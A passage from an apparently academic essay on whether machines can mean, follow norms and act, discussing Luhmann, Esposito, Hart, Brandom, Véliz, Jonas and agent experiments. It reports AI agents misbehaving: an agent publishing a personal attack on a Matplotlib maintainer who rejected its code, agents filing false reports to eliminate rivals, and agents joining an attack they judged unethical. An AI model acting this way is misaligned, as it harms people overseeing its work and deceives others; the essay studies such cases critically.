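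These requirements may be less demanding than they sound. Hardly anyone forms an explicit intention to use "elm" as others do. People follow common usage and accept correction, and language models do both fairly well. It seems reasonable to say that their sentences are about elms and gold, since these are ordinary English sentences, but it is less clear that the models themselves are referring to anything.

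Reference is not enough to give behaviour meaning in Weber's sense. Suppose a radio operator reads out a message in a language she does not know. The words refer to ships and harbours, but she means nothing about ships by saying them. To her, the behaviour means that she is doing her job. Weber's woodcutter need not refer to anything, yet his chopping has a meaning for him because he does it for a purpose. So a language model could be a full member of the linguistic community without having any purpose in writing. Whether a machine's goals are its own is a further question, which we cannot answer by examining its vocabulary or sensors.

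### Each expecting the other to choose

Some sociologists look for what is distinctive about social life in the relation between two parties rather than inside either of them. Talcott Parsons, and later Niklas Luhmann, described what they called *double contingency*. A choice is contingent if it could have gone another way. Contingency is double when each party's choice depends on what it expects the other to choose, and both know this. Two people at a doorway may each wait to see whether the other will go first. In principle they could wait indefinitely, but a nod or a gesture is usually enough for one of them to go through.

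For Luhmann, this situation is the precondition of communication, which takes place when a receiver understands that someone has conveyed some information. It does not consist of anyone's thoughts. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, gives the example of a man who waves away a fly. If an onlooker thinks he is saying goodbye, communication has occurred, whatever he had in mind. This seems to allow a machine with nothing in mind to communicate, provided its output is contingent. A watch does not qualify, because unpredictability in a watch is only a malfunction.

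Esposito argues that algorithms add no contingency of their own and offer only a virtual form of it. A child playing with a robotic toy meets the child's own contingency, reflected back. Learning algorithms do more, because they reflect other people. Google's original method of ranking web pages ignored the pages' content and counted the links people had made to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked pages. Someone who searches therefore encounters the choices of many other users in a reworked form, which Esposito calls "virtual double contingency". In the more recent *Answer engines and other communication partners*, Esposito treats language models as communication partners in their own right, but she still holds that they need not understand anything and that they are not an alter ego, a second self with whom one could change places.

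Other followers of Luhmann think even this concedes too much. Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* ("The Technical Contingency of Communication"), objects that communication in Luhmann's sense requires two systems that each refer to themselves, and a computer does not refer to itself. A computer can supply information but cannot convey it to someone or understand it. Höntsch therefore considers what Esposito describes a substitute for communication, not a kind of it. Luhmann was less sure, and in a passage Höntsch quotes, he wondered who communicates with whom when people piece together information from a computer, and whether his concept of communication still applied.

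Communication as Esposito describes it still needs participants who think, and she has written elsewhere that double contingency presupposes two consciousnesses, both unpredictable and self-determined. Two machines alone would then not have even the virtual form. This conclusion follows from her definitions, however, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that consciousness is necessary. Her claim that the contingency in an algorithm always comes from its users is more informative about how machines actually work, and it can be checked.

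Her main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned first from the games of human amateurs and then from millions of games against itself. Esposito argues that it could generate only possibilities already implicit in its data, and that it played without making predictions or imagining its opponent's perspective. Neither claim is very convincing. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible replies, which is a kind of prediction. Later in 2017, DeepMind presented its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than the version that beat Lee. People did supply the rules and the aim of winning, but they supply those to human players too.

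Language models are a better case for Esposito, since they learn from a huge amount of human writing. Roth and Lien (2026), in *When programmes disagree about programmes*, had ChatGPT and Gemini discuss a poem written as a short computer program. The program creates an object called "love" and crashes because nothing in the code can handle it. At first both models gave broadly emotional readings. By the time Roth and Lien were passing messages between them, Gemini was defending the crash as a sacrifice, while ChatGPT attributed it to a missing specification. They called each other cold and romantic, and each began to argue in character and to answer objections in advance. Roth and Lien suggest that programs which anticipate one another in this way go beyond virtual double contingency. They also mention credit scoring, where other organisations' programs anticipate and adapt to the results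 of the scoring programs.

This exchange is weak evidence. The two researchers carried every message, chose what to pass on, and introduced the concept of double contingency themselves. Both models then agreed that the concept described their conversation, but chatbots tend to agree with what people propose. Roth and Lien acknowledge all this and call the exchange an illustration, not a test. The most useful part came when they asked whether two language models were any different from two stones for which a person does all the talking. Gemini answered that language models, unlike stones, contain something like fossils of past communication. Roth and Lien observe that this concerns what the models are made from, which does not settle whether they are communicating now.

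The same distinction limits Esposito's argument. The agents in the naming game owed their abilities to human writing, but no user's choices explain why mixed histories led them back to M. Still, the experiment shows only that they responded to what their partners had done, while double contingency requires that they also respond to what their partners expected of them. The July message board comes closer, because its recruiters put pressure on other agents, which makes little sense if those agents' answers are already fixed. So machines can do more than mirror their users. It is harder to say whether each party also knows that the other's choice depends on its own, and if knowing requires consciousness, we cannot settle it from these records.

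### Coordination without meaning proper

Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Post-Turing Condition* that machines will come to coordinate in this way, but deny that they will mean anything by it. The paper divides human subjectivity into four dimensions: perception, representation, meaning, and "the Real", the physical world that anchors experience and limits what anyone can know. On this account, present language models work only with representations. A machine that continually corrected its representations against its own sensors would have what the paper calls artificial subjectivity, a point of view without any experience. *Synthetic sociality* is what results when many such machines deal with one another without people in between.

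In the mechanism Jelinek and colleagues describe, two machines are oriented to the same object. Each represents the object from its own position and in light of its own goals. The machines compare their representations, detect where these differ, and either negotiate a common version or carry on with different ones, depending on the task. This stabilises what they refer to and aligns what they do. Jelinek and colleagues say that this performs the function of meaning but is not "meaning proper".

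Their reason for withholding the word is not very clear. They hold that meaning arises from social relations, when several subjects are oriented to the same object and can go on disagreeing about it. The machines they imagine would also share an object and could sustain a disagreement. These machines differ only in not being subjects in the full sense, so the argument needs an independent account of what a subject is. Their four dimensions describe how people and machines differ but do not show why that difference prevents machines from meaning anything.

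Jelinek and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and they neither built nor tested a system. Steels's robots had already done something similar on a small scale by settling on words for objects that both could see. In the naming game, by contrast, the winning letter did not stand for anything. Jelinek and colleagues' main worry, which doesn't depend on whether the machines mean anything, is that people may have no part in interpreting the world if machines settle among themselves how to do it. They therefore want designers to build machines whose shared interpretations remain incomplete without a human being who can contest them.

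### Repeating a movement and knowing when to vary it

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch proposed a distinction that seems to make the question of meaning easier to test. *Mimeomorphic* actions, such as military drill, can be done by repeating the same movements, so someone who did not know what drill was for could reproduce it by copying. In *polimorphic* actions, the movements have to vary with the social situation, and only someone who understands the society knows how. Greeting a colleague is polimorphic, because a person who used exactly the same words and tone every morning would soon seem to be joking or unwell. The same movement can also be different actions, as when someone signs a cheque and then an autograph.

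Collins and Kusch thought that machines could take over mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones, because machines have not grown up in a society. Many of the machines discussed so far fit this view. The hospital robot slows down in the same way for a trolley as for a family following a relative's bed, whereas a porter would probably stop and stand back for the family. The naming-game agents, which tended to repeat a letter that had just matched, fit it too.

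Language-model agents fit it less well. They adjust their wording to the person and the occasion, so a chatbot writes a message of condolence differently from advice on a tax return. The July agents could not have recruited one another and shared out work by repeating a fixed set of movements. The visible part of the distinction, whether behaviour varies with the situation, therefore no longer separates people from machines.

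One remaining defence of Collins and Kusch's position is that the machines rely on people to notice when something has gone wrong. Pütz and Esposito (2024) studied what conversation analysts call repair, which is sorting out trouble in a conversation. They argue that chatbots manage it by using their human partners' feedback, not by understanding what is going on. That may well be right where a person is there to give feedback. The July agents had only each other, and they sometimes came into conflict. One would expect some failures of this kind if Pütz and Esposito are right, but people who share equipment also get in each other's way.

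The other defence is that social understanding has to keep up with a changing society. The Moltbook results support Collins and Kusch on this point, since the agents there hardly changed in response to one another. An agent may skilfully apply the customs it absorbed in training and still fail to pick up a new one from those around it.

A fair test would place agents in a group whose customs no training text describes, and where the same remark is polite in one setting and rude in another. The testers would then change the customs without telling the agents. If the agents adapted, Collins and Kusch would have to credit them with social understanding or accept that behaviour can vary in the right way without it. If they accepted the latter, they could still deny that machines understand, but they could no longer use their distinction to test for understanding.

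## Whether machines can hold one another to a norm

The second premise of the case against machine action is that taking part in social life requires treating conduct as correct or incorrect. Read strictly, this is a stronger requirement than Weber's, since he counted cyclists as acting socially when they swerve to avoid each other. But queues, debts, promises and apologies can exist only among parties who distinguish breaking a norm from doing something unexpected, and anyone who never made that distinction would miss most of social life. The premise is plausible enough to take seriously, and the harder question is whether machines fail to meet the requirement.

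### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, and the men take off their hats in church. Nobody minds if a neighbour stays at home on Saturday, but if a man keeps his hat on in church, someone will probably tell him to remove it. For Hart, going to the cinema is a habit, but taking off hats in church involves a rule. People criticise departures from a rule and regard the departure itself as a good reason for the criticism. At least some of them also treat the conduct the rule requires as a standard for everyone, including themselves.

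An observer who records only regularities will miss this critical attitude. He can learn by watching a road junction that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and that drivers who fail to stop tend to get into trouble. He treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, much as dark clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to blame anyone who doesn't. A machine trained only to predict and avoid penalties would be in the observer's position.

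For Hart, this attitude is a matter of demanding conformity to a rule, criticising lapses and admitting that criticism of one's own lapses is justified. People who accept a rule often feel under pressure to follow it, but he did not think the attitude was itself a feeling, and he saw no contradiction in someone's accepting a rule without feeling such pressure.

### How attitudes make norms

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argues that attitudes of this kind create norms. He rejects two simpler accounts. One treats every norm as an explicit rule, but a rule can be applied correctly or incorrectly, so we would need a second rule for applying the first, and so on without end. The other treats a norm as just a regularity, but any finite record of behaviour fits many regularities. If an agent has chosen M forty times, its record fits both "always choose M" and "choose M forty times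 and then Q". Whatever the agent does next will fit some regularity, so the record alone cannot show that anything is a mistake.

Brandom concludes that norms begin in practice, when members of a community treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. In his simplest example, people may enter a certain hut only if they show a particular leaf, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one. By beating the offender, they treat the entry as incorrect, though nobody has stated a rule. In a more developed practice, the offender might instead lose the right to attend a festival, a penalty that makes sense only to people who already recognise rights.

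People who punish a wrongful entry can beat the wrong man. If treating an entry as incorrect were only a tendency to beat someone, Brandom would have replaced a regularity in entering huts with a regularity in beating people, and his objection to the first would apply to the second. He therefore holds that assessments must themselves be open to assessment. This is consistent, but it means that he never explains norms in terms of anything simpler, so his book does not tell an engineer how to build machines that hold one another to a norm.

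In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have the corresponding normative attitudes, and a significant proportion know that the others have them. The group need not follow the principle much. A city can have a norm against dropping litter and still be filthy, as long as its people disapprove of littering and know that the others do too. Brennan and colleagues think that norms serve to make people accountable to one another, which requires people to know what others demand of them. If they are right, counting how often machines conform to a principle could not establish that the machines have a norm.

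### One agent out of line

Suppose that 24 agents playing the naming game have settled on M, and that one of them then plays Q. Both it and its partner lose points. As the game stands, the Q is only an outlier. Several things would have to be added before it was a breach:

1. *Detection.* The partner registers the Q as a departure from M.
2. *Sanction.* The partner or another agent does something to the Q player because of the departure, such as refusing to play with it, on top of the points that the game deducts anyway.
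3. *Acceptance.* The Q player treats the sanction as deserved, and not just as a cost.
4. *Appeal to a reason.* The agent that imposed the sanction can cite the standard when challenged, and the Q player can offer an excuse.
5. *Readiness to revise.* The agents can withdraw a sanction that they applied wrongly, and can change the rule if someone shows that M was a poor choice.

Detecting a violation takes a line of code, and adding sanctions is not much harder. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes multi-agent systems, built before language models, in which "guardian" programs watched the others and fined or excluded those that broke a rule. With detection and sanctions added, the 24 agents would have a policed convention.

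Acceptance is more demanding. A driver who parks on a yellow line every day and pays the fines without complaint treats the fines as a parking charge and has not accepted the rule. We would have better evidence that the Q player accepted the rule if it kept to M when no other agent could check, penalised others for playing Q, and protested when penalised after playing M. A programmer could write software that did all three.

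A language model can easily produce an excuse, so the way to test whether the agents appeal to reasons is to see how an excuse changes the other agents' response. "My record of earlier rounds was corrupted" should spare an agent that played Q from sanction, while "I prefer Q" should not. Agents can also drift away from a rule without revising it. A population may move from M to Q because a few agents keep playing Q, without any agent judging that the old rule was worse.

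None of these steps is obviously beyond a program. But if a programmer scripts them all, the standard is the programmer's, just as the exchange, not the trading algorithms, keeps order in MacKenzie's electronic queues. Experiments with language-model agents are more informative because the experimenters usually leave some of the steps to the agents.

### Experiments on enforcement

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would spend their own resources on enforcement. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The agents collectively earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each agent earned the most by giving nothing. Agents could also choose each round to join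 a group that allowed sanctions. Members of that group received 20 more tokens and could spend one to take three from another member or give another member one.

The human players in the experiment on which this one was based punished 1.66 times for every reward. The language models' ratios ranged from 0.00 to 0.88. Agents running Llama 3.3 gave an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the human average of 18.3, but punished only about six times for every hundred rewards. Rewards are weaker evidence of a normative attitude than punishments, because we also reward favours, which nobody owes us. But the most cooperative models gave one another little to punish. The models are also old now, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each at most five times.

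In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another. The agents marketed products on a simulated social network, competed as chatbot services or fished a shared lake. Their prompts contained rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Ye and Steinhardt had trained half the agents on harmful material unrelated to these tasks, such as bad medical advice, and the other half on harmless equivalents. In the simplest setup, a single report removed an agent from further play.

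The agents trained on harmful material broke the rules more often, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports. As a result, agents that had kept to the rules were removed almost as fast as those that had broken them. In the fishing simulation, these agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that any competitor's removal helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish. So the agents reported those whose removal would benefit them. A false report looks just like criticism but expresses no view that the other agent did wrong, so counting reports would overstate how many agents had a normative attitude.

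Ye and Steinhardt's best remedy was to make reports themselves answerable. If *v* of an agent's reports have turned out valid and *f* false, its reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where *k* sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at 2/3. With *k* = 3, one false report reduces this to 1/3 and a second to 1/6, and the system gives its later reports correspondingly less weight. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. It also goes some way toward Brandom's requirement that assessments be open to assessment. But a separate program judges the reports by a formula that the researchers chose, so the agents are not the ones holding each other to it.

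Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, come closest to measuring the attitude itself. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, the experimenters privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. When the agents could discuss the game, they came to agree on both, though less closely on what was acceptable. The standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for the typical contribution and from 1.01 to 0.32 for the acceptable one.

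Agents' answers about what was acceptable also helped to predict their behaviour. An agent that had given less than its own stated standard tended to give more in the next round, by about 0.21 tokens for each token of shortfall. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which declined to state a standard about a quarter of the time. Agents also rated one another, and poor ratings made it harder to find partners. The ratings did little to change the conduct of agents that gave less than the rest of their group, but discussion changed it considerably. The discussions soon became a formality, with little sign that agents were ready to revise, as counterproposals fell from 23% of messages in the first seven rounds to under 5% in the last six.

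Muralidharan and colleagues warn against treating the answers as mental states. They also fed the answers back into later prompts, and just asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. The questions may therefore have helped create the standard they were meant to detect. The experimenters also didn't ask what each agent thought the others considered acceptable, so the study doesn't test Brennan and colleagues' condition about shared knowledge.

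Outside the laboratory, Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook, a social network for agents. They classed 18.4% of the posts as containing instructions, and found that these drew cautionary replies more often than other posts did. Manik and Wang call such replies norm enforcement, but they identified them by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which can warn of a danger without rebuking anyone. The agents also had some prompting to reply. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes an instruction file that agents fetch from the site every 30 minutes, which encourages them to take part and to "be the friend who shows up".

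### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program library for drawing charts. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the agent had proposed a small improvement to the library. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires that a person who understands the change be involved in any new code. The AI Incident Database (2026) reprints Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, with extracts from the attack. The agent accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, attributed his decision to insecurity, and argued that projects should judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

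The attack has most of the outward marks of Hart's critical attitude. It cites a standard, treats a departure from it as a fault, and calls on others to agree. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. He also explained that he had set the task aside to teach beginners, and that this teaching would be wasted on an agent. Each party had therefore given a reason for its view of the rule.

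The agent may not have written the attack on its own. Its anonymous operator came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. In a later post, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to push back when necessary. The agent could edit this file and may have written some of those instructions itself.

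The file does not prove that the blame was empty, since people also learn from others when to take offence. Stronger evidence is that the agent later published an apology but left the attack online, which a person who was sorry would be unlikely to do. The operator had also been switching the agent between models from several companies, so what persisted between sessions was largely a set of text files. If an attitude is a lasting readiness to judge and respond in a certain way, there is little evidence that this agent had one.

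Even if the agent had taken the post down and never attacked anyone again, some critics would deny that it had answered for what it did. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly apologise or bear a sanction. On that view, no machine's behaviour could count as acceptance, however consistent it was.

### Feeling the pull of a reason

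The fullest argument for this position is in *Moral zombies* by Véliz (2021). Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and break promises as people do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as partial, real-life versions of moral zombies. She argues that a moral agent must be able to respond to reasons and answer to others. In her view, a fact gives someone a reason only if it matters to them, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel pleasure or pain.

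Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. For Véliz, the strain on the person's arms is not a reason for the robot, which has no idea what aching arms are like and is only following an instruction. She writes that an agent must be able to "feel the pull of reason" to change course because of a reason. Punishing a robot would be only for show, because locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values. On this view, a Q player that returned to M after a penalty would only have adjusted its output.

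Véliz also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it differently. This was a fair description of most software in 2021, but language-model agents do change their behaviour when someone gives them a reason in ordinary words. The July message board, where agents joined an attack they had recognised as unethical, is better evidence for her position. People also do what they believe is wrong, but they often feel bad about it, and Véliz could say that this feeling is the pull the agents lacked.

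She considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Her first answer is that programs follow proxies for moral reasons. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and however many exceptions its programmers added, a new case could still defeat the rule. This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that programs fail because they lack feeling. Her second answer, which she considers more important, is that blaming algorithms lets the people who build and use them escape responsibility. That is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it has no bearing on whether a machine has the attitude. Besides, holding an employee responsible does not excuse the employer.

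Véliz's argument is also narrower than the second premise. Like Klein's appeal to pleasure and pain, it is plausible for cruelty, but one can understand that Q is the wrong letter, or that a bishop may not move straight up the board, without ever having felt pain. Her argument therefore shows at most that machines cannot hold one another to moral norms.

A more general reply to Véliz is that normative attitudes are dispositions to assess and correct conduct, and that nobody has to feel them. A tennis umpire can call a ball out in the fourth hour of a match without feeling anything, and Hart's description of accepting a rule still fits the umpire. Véliz could answer that the umpire cares about something, if only about doing the job properly, while a machine never cares about anything. That may be true, but the answer assumes the third premise, that only a being to whom things matter can treat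 conduct as incorrect, so it can't support that premise.

Anyone who gives this reply must still say which dispositions count. A spam filter is disposed to remove certain messages, yet it hardly treats them as wrong. Brandom's objection to regularities explains why. The filter's past removals fit many patterns, and only the people who retrain it mark any of those removals as mistakes. An agent that reviewed its own assessments, withdrew the bad ones and accepted correction from other agents would be a much better candidate for having a normative attitude. Language-model agents already do some of this, though mostly by standards that people have put in their prompts. If an agent did all of it, by standards that it had worked out with other agents, a critic who still denied that it had a normative attitude would have to explain what feeling would add.

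## Action as something a living body feels and expresses

Some writers on biology argue that feeling would add concern for how things turn out. They hold that a creature needs this concern to mean something by its behaviour or to treat conduct as wrong, and that it has the concern because it has a body to keep alive. The case against machine action relies on this idea in its third premise, that things must matter to the doer, and its fourth, that they matter only to a being that feels the condition of its living body.

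Different people have developed different parts of this account, and they do not all agree. A dog and a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the parts. The dog has been running on a hot day and needs water. The vacuum cleaner is low on battery and has to get back to its charger.

### A thirsty dog and a robot vacuum

The dog loses water whenever it pants, and it will die if it doesn't replace that water. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), traced needs of this kind to metabolism. Unlike a stone, which persists by remaining the same lump of matter, an organism persists by exchanging its matter, building food and water into itself and getting rid of waste. Jonas called this "needful freedom" because the organism has some independence from the particular matter it contains at any moment but can never stop exchanging it. Writers who follow him use *precariousness* for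 the condition of a system that will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps renewing it.

A vacuum's battery also runs down, and its software steers it back to the dock when the charge is low. But a vacuum with a flat battery stays intact, and its owner can recharge it a year later, while a dog would die if it went that long without water. The vacuum also uses its power to turn its brushes and wheels, not to make them.

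Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, treat this difference as the source of an organism's goals. A cell makes its own proteins and fats, maintains the internal conditions in which they assemble, and controls what crosses its membrane. For Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, continuing this work is an organism's primary goal, which nobody gave it. The vacuum's goals, by contrast, come from its designers. The organism's goal also sets a basic standard for its conduct, by which the right thing to do is whatever keeps it alive.

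As the dog loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated and certain cells in its brain respond, making it feel thirsty, and the thirst moves it to look for water. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio defines feelings such as thirst as mental experiences of the body's state. An animal experiences its own *homeostasis* through them. Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal quantities, such as temperature or energy, within the limits a system needs to continue. Feelings are generally pleasant when this regulation is going well and unpleasant when it is going badly. Damasio distinguishes them from the body's automatic corrections, which need no feeling. For example, the dog's kidneys start saving water without the dog noticing. Feeling helps with problems the kidneys can't solve, such as finding a puddle.

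When the dog gets thirsty, a puddle it ignored this morning becomes important to it. Jaeger and colleagues call picking out what is important *relevance realization*, and they think every organism does it. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where indefinitely many features might affect what it should do. A feature is relevant if it helps or hinders the organism's goals, so nothing could be relevant to a being for which nothing was good or bad. An algorithm runs in a small world, where formal rules already determine what can be relevant. The vacuum responds to its dock's signal because its designers gave it a detector for that signal and a program that uses it.

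Adelina Brizio and Maurizio Tirassa go further in *Biological Agency* (2016), arguing that an organism's internal workings determine which parts of its surroundings exist for it, so each organism acts in its own subjective environment. Jaeger and colleagues give an example of how much these environments can differ. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, is so small that water is like syrup to it and it has to drill its way through, while a porpoise glides through the same water.

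Jonas thought that moving, perceiving and feeling belong together in animals. A plant's roots are usually in contact with the water they take up, but an animal has to get to what it needs. When the dog trots over to the puddle, it perceives the water from a distance, and desire keeps it going until it gets there.

The dog's hurried trot and hanging tongue also show anyone watching that it is thirsty. Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher who had also studied zoology, and the physiologist Frederik Buytendijk argued in 1925 that we see such conditions directly in a living body's behaviour and do not have to infer them. The vacuum's flashing red light shows that its battery is low, but only because a designer chose red to mean that.

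Plessner thought that an action had to aim at a result, not just express a condition. A wince expresses pain but has no aim. In *Laughing and Crying* (1941) he described laughter and tears as moments when people lose command of their bodies. The dog's trot is more than expression because it aims to end the thirst it expresses.

If the dog fails to find water, the failure is its own. Froese (2023) points out in *Irruption Theory* that an animal that cannot find water has failed at something, whereas a river that runs dry has not. The animal's body starts to malfunction, and the animal experiences this as something going wrong. If the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa on its way to the dock, only its owner minds, because the floor is still dusty.

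In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave a simpler account of purpose. They described purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at a goal, and explained an important kind of it by feedback, in which a system keeps correcting its course according to its remaining distance from the goal. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks its target. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and by its definition the vacuum has a purpose when it docks. Jonas replied that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, and to have its own it would need to care whether it hit, in addition to having sensors, motors and feedback.

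According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas based the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience as we live it, and not on scientific explanation. We know what it is to want something because we want things ourselves, and we recognise wanting in other living creatures. That recognition is a reasonable ground for ascribing a purpose to a dog, but its absence is a poor ground for denying one to a machine, because it may only show how unlike us the machine is.

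### Three conditions of agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) offers a version of the biological account that is easier to apply and does not mention feeling. It sets three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), be an active source of its interactions with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate this activity by a norm of its own (*normativity*).

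A gas in a container lacks individuality because the container holds it together. A desk, lamp and pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundaries depended on an observer in this way, the observer would also have to be an agent, with boundaries that depended on another observer, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore mark out their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues note that people usually count a robot as one thing because its parts hold together mechanically and because the whole does something its designer finds useful. Neither reason involves the robot marking out its own boundaries.

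Interactional asymmetry is harder to define. It can't just mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Nor does it help much to check statistically whether changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same physical events after the first split second, yet only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on a weaker idea, *modulation*, which they express in three equations:

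dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S; T), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. F and G describe how each changes under the influence of both, so up to this point the system and environment have equivalent roles. Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The system can change some of these conditions, p, and H describes how it does so during a limited period T. The diver changes the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely by pushing off with their legs, and gravity then produces the rest of the movement. The environment doesn't normally change the conditions of the interaction in this way.

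Someone with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but the tremor doesn't meet any norm of theirs, so it is not an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth does meet a norm of the kitten's own, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions, because it produces itself, steers by changing how its flagella rotate, and needs the sugar to go on existing.

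These conditions lead to a fuller definition of an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its dealings with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. "Autonomous" means that the system is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one, so that any of them would run down in isolation. The vacuum regulates its dealings with the room and helps to keep itself running by docking, but it is not autonomous in this sense because its wheels don't decay when its motor stops. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system as a whole to do the regulating. If a separate part applies a fixed norm whatever state the rest is in, as the vacuum's battery threshold does, they consider it an external constraint.

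Barandiaran and colleagues state that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes in the definition's network may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. In the later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, up to human autonomy. On either account, the dog's metabolism is one way of being an agent, and there could be others.

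### Whether an agent has to feel

Premise 4 requires a being that is both alive and able to feel, and few of these writers support both requirements. Barandiaran and colleagues require neither. Jaeger restricts agency to organisms but says that it needs no cognition or intention, so a bacterium qualifies. Brizio and Tirassa hold that we can understand agency only from the organism's own perspective, which they ground in consciousness and experience. Jonas is closest to them, since he found at least a trace of inwardness in all life. Damasio, however, thinks bacteria regulate themselves very capably without feeling anything, because feeling requires a nervous system.

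Jaeger argues that only organisms can be agents because an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Even a language model, he says, only completes text because its makers gave it that task. But a dog did not choose to want to live either, since natural selection shaped it to. An outside origin therefore cannot by itself disqualify a machine. Jaeger could answer that the dog's own metabolism now sustains its goal, while engineers and electricity companies sustain the program's. That difference is real, but it concerns what keeps a goal going, and a machine that maintained itself would be like the dog in that respect.

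Jaeger and colleagues also make a more technical argument that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms find what is relevant. They argue that an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it help to define one another, so nobody could list them in advance, and that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly. The July message board looks like a counterexample, because the agents found a way to communicate that their testers had not intended. They could say that this possibility was implicit in the models' training. But if everything a program does counts as implicit in its rules, no behaviour could be evidence against their claim.

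Froese asks how a motivation can make any difference to what a body does, and leaves the question of whether action needs experience for later work. He belongs to the *enactive* school, which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive. Its members tend to equate an animal's concern for water with what its whole body does to stay hydrated. Froese objects that the concern then has no effect of its own, because the physical activity alone explains what the animal does. He proposes that motivation shows up in the nervous system as *irruptions*, changes that its physical state does not fully determine. Irruptions should make neural activity less predictable, so he interprets findings that link action and consciousness to less predictable brain activity as a sign of them.

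This is weak support, because brain activity can be unpredictable for many reasons. Adding a random-number generator to the vacuum's software would make it less predictable without making it want anything. Froese's question is still a good one, and it is difficult for anyone who denies that machines can act. If the dog's thirst moves it entirely through signals and muscles, they have to explain why similar signals could not do the same for a machine.

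In *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations in the brain* (2015), Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker used light to switch on particular neurons in mice that had already drunk all the water they wanted. The mice immediately began to drink. They had a drive to drink although they didn't need water, just as the dog's kidneys respond to a need without any feeling. Evidently, the signal that moves an animal to drink normally tracks its need for water but can occur without that need. The mice may well have felt thirsty, though the experiment cannot show whether they did. A critic who thinks that only the feeling made their drinking an action needs a further argument, because the signal would explain the movement either way.

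The word "matter" causes much of the trouble. An outcome can matter to a creature because the creature's survival depends on it, because it is a failure by the creature's own standard, or because it feels bad. All three are true when a dehydrated dog can't find water, so it is easy to overlook that they are different. A bacterium that runs out of sugar will die, though it probably doesn't feel bad, while a mathematician who finds a mistake in her proof feels bad without being in any danger.

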